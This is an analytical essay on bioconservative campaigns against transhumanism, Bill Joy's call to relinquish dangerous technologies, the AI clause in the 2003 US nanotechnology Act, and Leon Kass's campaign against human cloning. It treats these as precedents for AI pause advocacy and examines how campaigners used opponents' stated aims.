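# Bioconservative campaigns against transhumanism as a precedent for AI pause advocacy

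## Transhumanists, their opponents and the argument from stated aims

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. A small movement formed around it in the 1990s. In the 2000s several prominent critics, whom transhumanists came to call bioconservatives, cited the movement's hopes as a reason to limit cloning, embryo research and human enhancement (the use of medicine or technology to raise capacities above the healthy norm). Some people who now campaign for an AI pause, a temporary or conditional halt to the development of the most capable AI systems, argue similarly, quoting technologists who expect machines to succeed humanity and would not mind if they did. The earlier campaigns are old enough for us to know which of their demands became law, and on what grounds.

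### What transhumanists hoped for

The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the belief that the human species could transcend itself as a whole. *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), describes how an organised movement formed a generation later. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. The Institute held conferences, but its email list probably mattered more, since many people first met transhumanist ideas there. Its early politics were libertarian, and More's principles included "spontaneous order" until he replaced it with "open society". In 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian, founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to include people of all political views and partly to avoid the cultishness that critics saw in the earlier gatherings.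 By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and volunteers did all its work.

In the Association's Transhumanist Declaration, members looked forward to overcoming "aging, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering, and our confinement to planet Earth". Some of the means, such as drugs for memory and wakefulness or genetic testing of embryos before implantation, already existed or looked close. Others, such as transferring a human mind to a computer ("uploading"), were speculative. To upload a mind, someone would have to scan a brain in fine detail (perhaps by slicing it thinly and imaging the slices), reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan, and run the network as a program on a powerful computer. The resulting mind could live in a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the original person would survive. A posthuman would be a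 being, descended from humans or created by them, whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. It could be an upload with greatly expanded powers or a biological person with a lifespan and intellect far beyond ours.

The Declaration supports wide personal choice over such techniques, but it also warns that some realistic scenarios end in the loss of most or all of what people value, and it calls for heavy spending to reduce the danger. Transhumanists also differed in their politics. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, James Hughes, the sociologist who became the Association's secretary after 2001, identified the libertarian Extropians, the liberal democrats of the Association, a radical democratic strand and a neo-Nazi strand.

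### Who opposed them

Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, thought that technical mastery over the body would erode the meaning people find in sex, work, eating and the life cycle. He did not claim he could prove this. As Bostrom summarises Kass's view, revulsion at a practice is not a moral argument, but it can express a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words.

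Francis Fukuyama, a political theorist on the same council, called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea in 2004. His worry was more political than Kass's. He argued that liberal democracy depends on a quality, which he called Factor X, that all human beings share and that grounds their equal rights. He conceded that no single trait, such as reason, language or sentience, captures Factor X. In his view, it combines all of these in a human whole and depends on the genetic endowment of the species. He worried that engineering this endowment could remove the basis for equal rights, perhaps without anyone noticing. Both Kass and Fukuyama think that there is a human nature and that the law should protect it.

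The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas does not rely on that premise, which is why *What is Bioconservatism?* (Suuronen 2024) separates him from Fukuyama. Habermas argues that people can treat each other as moral equals, each responsible for his or her own life, because nobody designed anybody else. A parent who selects enhancements for a child breaks that symmetry. The child grows up with a body shaped by another person's intentions and may no longer see herself as the undivided author of her life. On this view, the parent damages the child's freedom, and Habermas denies outright that his argument assumes a natural boundary which technology must not cross.

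On the American left, the main objection was inequality. In *The New Technologies of Human Genetic Modification* (2002), the Center for Genetics and Society demanded national and global bans, intended to be permanent, on reproductive cloning (creating a cloned embryo to bring a child to birth) and germline modification (changing the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that later generations inherit). It asked for effective regulation of everything else, including embryo research. The group feared that rich parents would buy genetic advantages for their children until social classes became something like separate species. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi went further and proposed making inheritable modification a crime against humanity, because they thought posthumans and ordinary humans might end up enslaving or slaughtering one another.

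Hughes (2006) called the religious right the "backbone and anchor" of a coalition that also included radical ecologists. But religious conservatives' priorities were often the reverse of the Center's. Wolfson (2003) observed that many pro-life campaigners objected less to reproductive cloning, which, however misguided, at least aims to produce a baby, than to research cloning, in which a scientist creates a cloned embryo for study or for its stem cells and destroys it.

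The word "bioconservative" was mostly a label used by opponents, and it is unclear who coined it. Dale Carrico (2004), in *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"*, offered it as a replacement for "luddite", which he found insulting and usually inaccurate. He used it for people on the right or left who strongly oppose the genetic, prosthetic or cognitive modification of human beings and appeal to "the natural" as a moral standard. Bostrom (2005), in *In defense of posthuman dignity*, applied the word to Kass, Fukuyama and Annas, and to the writers Wesley Smith, Jeremy Rifkin and Bill McKibben.

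Some people labelled bioconservative do not fit Carrico's definition. Suuronen classes Habermas as a bioconservative but acknowledges that he never identified as a conservative. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society did not discuss the word "bioconservative", but she rejected the substance of the charge. When the legal scholar Hank Greely wrote that the "lure of naturalness" drew her group to its position, she replied in their exchange *All in the Genes* (Darnovsky and Greely, 2008) that the group explicitly based its opposition on social justice and equality.

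Roache and Clarke, in *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance*, propose a stricter definition. Their bioconservative holds that enhancement is intrinsically wrong and that the state should therefore ban or severely restrict it. They call someone who would restrict particular enhancements only because of their consequences a "biomoderate". By this definition, Darnovsky's group is not bioconservative on its stated grounds. The looser usage, which applies to anyone who would restrict biotechnologies that alter human nature, covers everyone above. It is convenient for a history of campaigns because these people could sound very much alike. In *Bioethics and the Progressive Neocons*, a writer for Reason printed statements from left and right without names and found it hard to tell which was which, though he admitted to cherry-picking the issues. But the looser usage obscures how different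 their preferred laws could be.

### Successionism

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly holds it. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Émile Torres (2025), a critic of successionism, quotes Page at second hand as believing that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Torres also quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that humans should "engineer our extinction" so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives.

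Transhumanists want to change humans, while successionists accept their replacement. For example, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated and then said yes. He wanted a far deeper transformation of body and mind than medicine now offers, but he would rather have his body than become a computer program that simulates him. Torres counts both views as "pro-extinctionism" because both aim to supplant *Homo sapiens*. This seems to overlook a difference, since transhumanists envisage a living person who chooses the change and goes on living afterwards, while a successionist can be content with a future in which humans have no part. Uploading is harder to classify, because if the copy is not the original person, then people who upload themselves have died and something else has taken their place.

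The writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "the human era will be ended" shortly after. A person can expect this outcome without welcoming it. Caring about machine minds does not make someone a successionist either. The Transhumanist Declaration, for example, favours the well-being of artificial intellects alongside that of humans and animals.

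### Three uses of an opponent's stated aims

A campaigner may quote an opponent's hopes as evidence of what the opponent intends to do, as evidence of where a small first step will lead, or as a contrast of values meant to bring people to a cause. Each use needs different support, which is easy to miss because the same quotation often serves all three purposes. The Center for Genetics and Society's 2002 booklet, which devotes a section to quotations from "advocates of a new eugenics", is a good example.

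#### Evidence of intent

The argument from stated aims works only if the speaker has some power over the technology. A philosopher's wish for posthuman descendants is very weak evidence of what a laboratory will do if he neither runs nor funds it, and the volunteers of the World Transhumanist Association were in roughly that position. Some of the people whom the Center for Genetics and Society quoted were closer to the science. James Watson, the first director of the Human Genome Project, had asked what was wrong with adding genes to make better human beings. Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, organised a 1998 symposium on engineering the human germline and said he wanted to make the subject "acceptable". Even so, the participants thought the first clinical trials were at least one to two decades away, and no researcher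 had yet proposed one.

The speaker must also be stating an aim. The Center for Genetics and Society wrote that Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton, "looks forward" to a future in which genetic modification determines children's health, appearance, abilities and lifespan. It added that he "acknowledges" that the cost would over time divide society into the "GenRich" and the "Naturals". The first may be an aim, but the second is a forecast, and the Center quoted it at length as part of Silver's "vision of the future". Its own list of quotations also includes a later essay in which Silver says that a "severed humanity" could be the legacy of unfettered global capitalism, which reads more like a warning. Torres quotes a remark that raises a similar problem. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to bring about superintelligences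 (AI systems that outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) that care about each other. This conditional remark is evidence of how Yudkowsky ranks some outcomes, but the years he had spent trying to work out how to make such a system friendly to humans are much better evidence of what he meant to do.

The booklet's best argument about intent hardly depends on quotation. It comes from a 1998 letter to *Nature* by the Cambridge biologist Anne McLaren, which the Center reprinted. Couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can almost always have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Germline engineering is therefore nearly pointless for preventing disease, and a scientist who presses for it anyway presumably wants enhancement. McLaren asked Watson to say so if that was what he wanted, but his words would only confirm what the technique's uses already suggest.

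Even if a campaigner establishes what someone intends, the case for a ban must still identify a harm. A chemist who hopes to live forever may produce a drug that only cures a disease, and nobody would refuse the drug because of his hopes. Motive matters most where the law leaves the person discretion, because it helps legislators guess how he will use that discretion and how far to trust his promises of restraint.

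#### Evidence of where small steps lead

An argument of this kind can work without powerful speakers, but it needs a mechanism by which the first step makes the later ones more likely, and a reason to think that legislators could not stop somewhere in between. The CBC Network (2004), a bioethics campaign group, offered little of either when it advertised a conference with the warning that a drive toward a posthuman world was "following just behind" human cloning. The warning put one after the other but did not show that the first would cause the second.

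The Center for Genetics and Society made a better argument, because it relied on claims about parents, scientists and legislators that can be checked. It quoted the economist Lester Thurow, who wrote that parents who declined to add 30 points to a child's IQ would have "the stupidest child in the neighborhood". Thurow was describing competitive pressure, which would affect parents whether or not he approved of it. The Center also thought that advocates of cloning hoped to produce a child before any global ban was in place, so that opposition would weaken once a cloned child existed. And it worried that lax rules on embryo testing and research would erode the commitment to forgo the two practices it wanted to ban. An enthusiast's prediction adds little to claims like these, since enthusiasts tend to overrate how fast and how far their technology will go.

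The Center's own programme also counts against the strongest slippery-slope claim, that permitting the research leads inevitably to posthumans. The Center wanted firm bans at two points and regulated research short of them. If such bans can hold, the research can go ahead without that result. A campaigner who wants to forbid the research itself therefore has to explain why a later ban would fail or come too late.

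#### A contrast of values

Campaigners who quote their opponents' aims show an audience what some people on the other side want and ask whether the audience wants it too, so the quotation need not predict anything. That is a fair question in a democracy, but the people quoted have to be typical of their side, or at least influential on it. The Center for Genetics and Society was careless about this. It described a single new ideology, devoted to the market and grounded in social Darwinism, and reprinted a paper on the politics of transhumanism to show that the movement was attracting committed proponents. The description fits the early Extropians fairly well, but not Hughes, who wanted governments to make enhancement safe and available to everyone. Yet the Center's list puts Hughes right after Glayde Whitney, an advocate of eugenics who, as the Center noted, wrote the foreword to a book by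 a former Ku Klux Klan leader.

The disagreement about values also has to be relevant to the measure being decided. A patient who hopes for a stem-cell treatment can oppose a ban on research cloning without any interest in posthumans, and quoting Stock does not answer her objection. The contrast does help in building a coalition. The Center for Genetics and Society appealed to people of "different nations, cultures, religions and philosophies", and such people can reject the same future for different reasons, though they may still disagree about what to prohibit. Early in 2002 the Center reported strong support in Congress for a ban on reproductive cloning and sharp disagreement about research cloning.

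## Bill Joy's call to relinquish dangerous technologies, 2000–2003

In April 2000, two years before the Center for Genetics and Society issued its booklet, *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Software that Joy wrote as a student had grown into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. His essay expanded on a talk he had given the previous October, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (manipulating matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics could together drive humanity extinct. His demand was much broader than the booklet's: he wanted people to give up the most dangerous parts of all three. His subject was closer to that of present-day calls to halt AI than cloning or embryo research is.

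### What Joy took from Kurzweil and Moravec

Joy dated his alarm to an evening in a hotel bar in 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil say that humans would become robots or fuse with them. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but he changed his mind because he respected Kurzweil's record as an engineer, which included building the first reading machine for blind people. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described a future where humans became nearly immortal by merging with machines. After reading it, Joy was sure that Kurzweil was understating the danger.

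The passage that troubled Joy most in Kurzweil's book was several reprinted paragraphs by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski argued that people could gradually become so dependent on intelligent machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. Kurzweil named him only on the next page, and Joy began handing friends the book and watching their faces as they turned the page. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

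Joy also drew on *Robot*, by Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec pointed out that when a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, he argued, robots would do the same to humans by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until biological people could not afford to live. He added that no such market exists, and that governments could tax the robot industries to keep humans in comfort, perhaps for a long while. Joy quoted this qualification too, but it did not reassure him, because Moravec still expected robots to succeed us eventually.

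Joy mainly cited Kurzweil and Moravec as experts on what was possible, and did not accuse either of plotting anything. Citing enthusiasts this way is sensible when they concede something awkward, as Kurzweil did when he put humanity's chance of "making it through" at only better than even. But skill at building reading machines or mobile robots does not make someone a reliable forecaster of machine intelligence decades ahead.

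Joy's own contribution to the forecast was about hardware. He had expected the steady growth in computing power known as Moore's law to reach physical limits around 2010. Then colleagues told him that circuits made from individual molecules were becoming practical, and he concluded that by 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this would probably be enough for an intelligent robot, and that from there it was a small step to a robot species that makes improved copies of itself. In a reply that the Foresight Institute excerpted as *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected that faster chips do not have to become smarter, let alone replicate. He was right that Joy had left a gap in the argument, but that gap is not evidence that Joy's conclusion is false.

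Joy also disliked the future that these writers described. His friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, told him that people would merge with machines gradually and get used to it. Joy thought it far more likely that a person downloaded into a machine would not be human in any sense we understand. He also thought it arrogant to design a "replacement species" when engineers could not yet make software reliable. Joy thus drew on these writers' forecast but disagreed with their values. Even a reader who found uploading attractive would still have had reason to worry about the forecast.

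### Self-replication and relinquishment

Joy believed that the new technologies differed in kind from nuclear weapons because one robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. A government needed rare materials, closely guarded information and large installations to build a nuclear weapon. Knowledge alone might be enough to make an engineered plague or a self-copying machine, so a small group or even one person could cause destruction on the scale of a war, whether deliberately or by accident. Joy quoted a warning by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler that artificial "bacteria" could outcompete natural ones and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a scenario known as "gray goo". Joy also saw a difference in who was developing the technologies. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century, but companies were developing these technologies for profit and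 would be reluctant to stop.

Joy rejected two ways of living with the danger. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Drexler had proposed a shield of defensive nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared that it could attack the biosphere itself. He thought the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

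Joy envisaged enforcing relinquishment through inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to open up proprietary work, presumably in return for new protection of their intellectual property. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report violations even at high personal cost. Joy acknowledged that inspection becomes harder the more a forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one, and that these technologies do not divide neatly into commercial and military uses.

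Joy took hope from the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons and from the later treaties banning biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. A powerful state can evidently give up a whole class of weapon. But the 1972 treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme after signing it. The United States also gave up only the weapons, and its scientists kept studying the biology behind them. The treaties offer much less support for limiting the knowledge itself, which is what Joy was asking for.

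In the short term, Joy hoped for a larger discussion. He proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the matter alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control. He did not list the research that should stop or draft a law.

### The same authors in McKibben and Rubin

In *Enough* (2003), the environmental writer Bill McKibben argued that rich societies should decide that the powers they already had were enough. His main target was germline modification, but he treated it, nanotechnology and intelligent robots as parts of one movement away from ordinary human life, and he used forecasts by Kurzweil and Moravec to show how far that movement might go. The forecasts add little to the case against germline modification, since altering an embryo does not bring Moravec's robots any closer. They give more support to McKibben's general claim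 that some people at the frontier of technology would not stop at any point he would recognise as human.

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (2003), Charles Rubin's essay in the first issue of the conservative journal *The New Atlantis*, was entirely about the contrast of values. It opened with Moravec's picture of a world in which "artificial progeny" have usurped the human race, alongside a similar passage by Gregory Paul and Earl Cox. Rubin called these writers and Kurzweil "extinctionists". He was struck more by their advocacy of the end of humanity than by their prediction of it. To show that they were not cranks, he noted that NASA, the Office of Naval Research and the Pentagon's research agency had supported Moravec's work. This is some evidence that Moravec had influence, though the agencies were funding robots that could navigate, and presumably not his views on human extinction.

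Rubin's best argument draws on Moravec's own account of uploading, which is supposed to let a person survive as a pattern of information after the body has gone. Moravec conceded that immortals would have to replace themselves bit by bit to keep up with their competitors, until their present memories and interests lay in "a dusty archive". Rubin asked who the "we" that survives would then be. Someone who wants to live for a very long time has no obvious reason to want this. Humans also can't assume that their successors would share their idea of a good world, since the successors would keep only the human traits that suited them. Kurzweil himself expected the robots to devote about half of their computing power to security.

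The argument is stronger against Moravec than against a transhumanist who wants a healthy body for two hundred years, but it does not depend on robots ever arriving.

Rubin recommended that people develop a better account of what is worthwhile in a finite human life, but he did not ask for a ban. He admired the characters in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, who destroy most of their machines to preserve their humanity, and he suggested that the time to act might be before machines revealed their full capacities. Yet he thought limiting the power of computers was unpromising, because people already relied on them so heavily and there was no natural place to stop. He also observed that commercial, military and medical incentives would drive much of the research whatever the extinctionists wanted. If he was right, refuting them would not slow the research much.

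### The replies to Joy

Kurzweil accepted part of Joy's conclusion. In *Promise + Peril* (2000), he argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. His alternative to Joy's proposal became known as "fine-grained relinquishment". In remarks that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group founded by Drexler, reprinted as *Fine grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*, he said that relinquishment "at the right level" should be part of the response. As an example, he cited the institute's proposed guideline that nanotechnologists forgo machines able to replicate in a natural environment. He opposed broad relinquishment, and in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* he called giving up technological advancement "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations.

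The two men disagreed less than it appears, because Joy's argument is mostly about self-replication, which a guideline against replicators in the wild addresses directly. They differed over whether researchers could safely do everything short of building such a replicator. Joy feared that the breakthrough to uncontrolled replication might come suddenly, so a rule against only the last step could take effect too late. He also wanted verification, which a voluntary guideline does not provide.

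Max More of the Extropy Institute was much more hostile, arguing in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that relinquishment could not work and would be wrong even if it could. He said six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies with such medical and military value, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only responsible people gave up the research, reckless ones would be left with the most powerful tools. He preferred to speed up research in open societies, especially on defences. Like Kurzweil, he accepted narrow voluntary limits, such as designing nanomachines to stop working without some rare ingredient.

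More's ethical objection was that delay would also harm people, since billions suffer from diseases that the technologies might cure. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people have learned to excuse. He also complained that Joy had concentrated on Moravec's frightening scenario and never discussed Kurzweil's, in which humans enhance themselves and keep pace with the machines. That complaint was unfair, because Joy did discuss merging with machines and doubted that the result would still be human.

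More then wrote that mere survival was "ethically and spiritually inadequate", and that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved humanity's odds. This was a very useful quotation for campaigners, but it was conditional, like Yudkowsky's remark about sacrificing humanity. More had already put the chance of successful global relinquishment at practically zero, and he expected partial relinquishment to make disaster more likely.

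In a 2000 response to Joy, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid objected that he had extrapolated from the technology alone and ignored the social institutions, such as governments, courts, markets and protest movements, that redirect technologies as they develop. An example in Joy's essay supports their point. He noted that the public seemed to be rejecting unlabelled genetically modified food, although American farmers already grew such crops on a huge scale. The objection is strong against forecasts that treat the future as settled, but weaker against a call for restraint, because institutions restrain technologies partly in response to alarms like Joy's. It also does little to address the risk of a laboratory accident that spreads before any institution can respond.

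### The AI clause in the nanotechnology Act

Joy's essay came up in Congress within three years. On 9 April 2003 the House Science Committee held a hearing on *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* to consider H.R. 766, a bill to fund nanotechnology research. The briefing paper for the hearing noted that many experts dismissed Joy's predictions as closer to science fiction than to science, but credited him with energising a debate that Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about swarms of predatory nanorobots, had since revived. Joy did not testify, but Kurzweil, one of the four witnesses, wrote in his testimony that there was "a moral imperative" to continue the pursuit of knowledge.

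The bill already provided for research on societal and ethical concerns, which a National Science Foundation workshop had recommended in 2001. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, extended this research to AI. *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (Semiconductor Digest, 2003) reported that on 1 May the committee adopted his amendment, which made clear that the research should cover the environment and the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence". Sherman's reasons were close to Joy's. In *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (The Hill, 2003), he said that one of humanity's last significant choices might be whether an engineered organism or a computer would replace it as the dominant species. He compared the technology to nuclear weapons and found cloning the least interesting of the new technologies.

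Sherman also proposed reserving 5 per cent of the research money for studying social and ethical implications, but the committee voted this down. On the bill's figures of $2.36 billion over three years, that would have been about $39 million a year. According to Semiconductor Digest, Mike Roco, the director of the federal nanotechnology programme, said after the April hearing that the programme would spend $40 million in 2004 on societal and educational implications. His figure included education, so the two are not quite comparable, but the committee was arguing more about whether to guarantee the money than about adding a large new sum.

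The House passed H.R. 766 on 7 May, but the text that became law was a Senate bill, S. 189, which the House took up on 20 November, according to the Congressional Record. By then the wording had changed. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* requires the national programme to ensure that ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns "are considered" during development. These include the potential use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Sherman is the likely source of the reference to AI, though someone else may have written the final phrase. The clause covers AI only where nanotechnology helps to create it, so it would not apply to a superhuman system built on ordinary chips.

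The clause required officials to fund research on these concerns, include it in the work of the new nanotechnology centres, and arrange public discussions. Congress suggested several formats for the discussions, including citizens' panels, which the political theorist Langdon Winner, another of the April witnesses, had proposed in his testimony, as he recounted in *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in Congress* (2003). Congress also ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to make a one-time study of whether responsible development needed standards, guidelines or strategies, covering self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The council published its review of the programme in 2006 as *A Matter of Size*. The Act did not require anyone to restrict research in response.

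No section of the Act halts or delays any research. It authorises about $3.7 billion over four years for nanotechnology, one of the three technologies Joy had asked to limit. Its stated purposes include American leadership in the field and faster deployment by industry. The clause on AI was still in the statute after its most recent amendment, in December 2022.

Sherman returned to the subject in *Engineered Intelligence*, a speech he gave in 2007 and updated in 2013. He said he had urged the Pentagon's research agency to build useful computers that lacked self-awareness, or at least ambition, by which he meant an instinct to survive and a desire to act on the world to ensure that survival. He thought that, with planning, people could enjoy the benefits of computing and then "pause and decide" whether to create a new intelligent species.

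## Leon Kass and the campaign to ban human cloning, 1997–2005

Leon Kass asked for less than Joy, who wanted the world to give up parts of three technologies and never drafted a law. Kass wanted to ban one technique, human cloning, and by 2001 he had a bill to support. His campaign began in 1997, after scientists in Scotland announced they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission to report on it within ninety days. The commission concluded that trying to create a child by cloning was morally unacceptable "at this time", because nobody could yet do it safely. It recommended a federal ban that Congress would review after three to five years.

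Kass, a physician and biochemist at the University of Chicago, had been writing against human cloning since 1967. He welcomed the proposed ban but thought the commission had justified it poorly. If safety was the only agreed objection, there would be no agreed reason for a ban once the technique became safe.

### What repugnance is supposed to show

Kass published his own case in *The New Republic* in June 1997 and expanded it for a law review as *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998). He started from the words people used about human cloning, such as "grotesque" and "revolting", and argued that we could learn something from this reaction. He thought no argument could fully account for our horror at father-daughter incest, and that explaining it only by the genetic risks of inbreeding misses most of what is wrong with it. Yet we do not conclude that the horror is baseless. In his view, people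 likewise sense that cloning violates something they rightly value before they can say what, and anyone who wants to dismiss such widespread revulsion as superstition has to justify doing so.

The standard objection is that disgust has a poor record as a moral guide. Many white Americans once felt it about interracial marriage. Critics nicknamed Kass's idea the "yuck factor", and more than a decade later they were still attacking it as an appeal to irrational feeling, according to BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor*. The objection also applies to Kass's own earlier work. In 1971 he published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* asking whether in vitro fertilisation (IVF) amounted to unethical experiments on the unborn. By the time he wrote about Dolly, clinics all over the United States offered IVF and few people were still shocked by it.

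Kass anticipated the objection. He acknowledged that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them, though he added that this was not always for the better. He claimed only that repugnance expresses wisdom in "crucial cases", so a list of past mistakes does not refute him. But he gave no way to recognise a crucial case apart from the reasons we can find for the revulsion, so his argument depends mostly on those reasons. Repugnance is a weak reason to send a scientist to prison, though it may be a good reason to hesitate and look for an argument.

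One of Kass's arguments was that cloning was so unsafe that trying to clone a person would be an unethical experiment on the resulting child. The Scottish team had transferred 277 adult nuclei into sheep eggs and implanted 29 embryos to get one live lamb, and cloned animals that survived birth often had serious defects. Almost everyone accepted this argument, including most defenders of research on cloned embryos.

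His other arguments were meant to hold even if cloning became safe. A cloned child might be his father's twin, and people would always compare him with the original. Defenders of cloning replied that a person is more than a set of genes. Kass pointed out that the same defenders opposed cloning anyone without consent, which would make little sense if being copied took nothing from a person. He also thought that a child whose makers have chosen all his genes is not their equal, an argument Habermas would later make about enhancement in similar terms. Kass wrote that ordinary parents have hopes for a child, while cloning parents would have expectations, because parents who chose to copy a basketball star, for example, would care whether the boy could play.

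These worries are reasonable, but they depend on guesses about how parents of cloned children would behave, since Kass had no cloned children to study. Some parents might want a clone only because they could not have a child any other way. Kass replied that such cases are misleading, because the principle that allows them also allows cloning a basketball star.

### Why cloning was the place to stop

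By 2001 Kass was more interested in mobilising people who already disliked cloning but thought it unstoppable than in persuading the undecided. He wrote "Preventing a Brave New World" for *The New Republic* that May, and in June he submitted it to a House subcommittee as his testimony on *The Ethics of Cloning* (2001). The title came from Aldous Huxley's novel, in which a world state manufactures contented, shallow people. Kass thought a free society could reach the same condition without a dictator, because each step towards it offers something people want, such as health or a longer life. In his view, a society decides on one discovery at a time, each of which looks harmless by itself, and never votes on their combined result.

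Kass thought cloning was unusually well suited to a ban. It was a distinct technique, and so difficult that the authorities could know many of the likely practitioners by name. Few people wanted it and most opposed it. Companies had little money invested in it so far, other countries were already banning it, and medicine would lose nothing important if nobody ever produced a cloned child. Kass told readers who worried more about germline modification than cloning to support the ban anyway, because they would not get a better opportunity to establish public control over biotechnology. He called cloning the "opening skirmish" of a long battle against eugenics and a posthuman future.

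This is mostly an argument about political opportunity, and quite a good one, but the features that made cloning easy to ban also made it unrepresentative. Hardly anyone wants cloning, so winning a vote against it would not show that legislators could resist a treatment for ageing, which a great many people would want.

Kass also made a slippery-slope argument about principles. Defenders of cloning appealed to reproductive freedom, which he argued has no limits if it means a right to have a child of one's own choosing by any means. The legal scholar John Robertson had defended parents' wish to ensure that a child is healthy and has "good chances in life". Kass answered that being over eight feet tall would probably give a child some very good chances. He preferred a norm of health, and he had no objection in principle to treating genetic disease in an embryo or fetus. His argument is strong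 against someone who thinks reproductive freedom is absolute, but weak against legislators who would permit one use of a technique and forbid another. Kass himself noted that legislators do this when they allow organ transplants but ban the sale of organs.

#### The posthuman hopes in Kass's essays

In his 2001 essay, Kass wrote of "evangelists" who were "zealously prophesying a post-human future" and a "cheering claque of sci-fi enthusiasts, futurologists, and libertarians", but he did not name or quote any transhumanists. The people he named were established scientists. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg had written about the eugenic advantages of cloning in 1966. The biologist Bentley Glass had told the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 1971 that every child had an "inalienable right to a sound heritage", and that parents would one day have no right to burden society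 with a malformed child. Kass also quoted James Watson's remark that if scientists helped people not to be sick, the public would be on their side.

These men had more standing in science than any transhumanist, and Glass's remark is alarming. But the remark was thirty years old, and neither Glass nor Lederberg was trying to clone anyone in 2001. For the bill in front of Congress, Kass had much better evidence in Panos Zavos, a reproduction specialist in Kentucky. Zavos had announced that he planned to clone a child and claimed to have thousands of emailed requests, though there was reason to doubt that he could carry out the plan. His plans were not evidence of a posthuman future, since he was offering cloning to people who wanted children.

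The Foresight Institute observed in a short reply, *New Republic article advocates a ban on human cloning*, that Kass appeared to take "post-human" to mean a future without humans, or at least without human values as he defined them. Because his essay was vague about who wanted what, readers would not learn from it that some transhumanists hoped to keep and extend those values.

### From cloned children to cloned embryos

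Kass said that his four objections in 2001 were all to reproductive cloning. He thought research on cloned embryos raised the same moral objections as research on any embryo. He still wanted to ban the creation of cloned embryos altogether, as a "fence around the law".

Kass had not always thought that a law against reproductive cloning also had to ban cloning embryos for research. Two bills came before the Senate in 1998. Democrats Edward Kennedy and Dianne Feinstein wanted to prohibit the transfer of a cloned embryo to a woman's uterus, while Republicans Bill Frist and Christopher Bond wanted to prohibit making the embryo. The pro-life movement could not support the Democratic bill because it allowed scientists to create and destroy embryos. Scientists and the biotechnology industry opposed the Republican bill and persuaded a dozen Republican senators not to let it come to a vote. Kass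 and others then looked for a "third way", a law that would ban reproductive cloning and leave the question of research open. He concluded that nobody could write one that both sides would accept.

Kass thought a ban on cloning babies would be hard to enforce unless it also covered the creation of cloned embryos. If laboratories could make the embryos, he argued, they would accumulate stocks of them, and no inspector could track where each one went. Transferring an embryo is simple and happens in the privacy of a clinic. If the authorities did discover an illegal pregnancy, no government would force the woman to have an abortion, and after the birth few people would want to punish anyone. Kass also found it morally perverse for the law to permit the creation of an embryo and then make it a crime to let it live.

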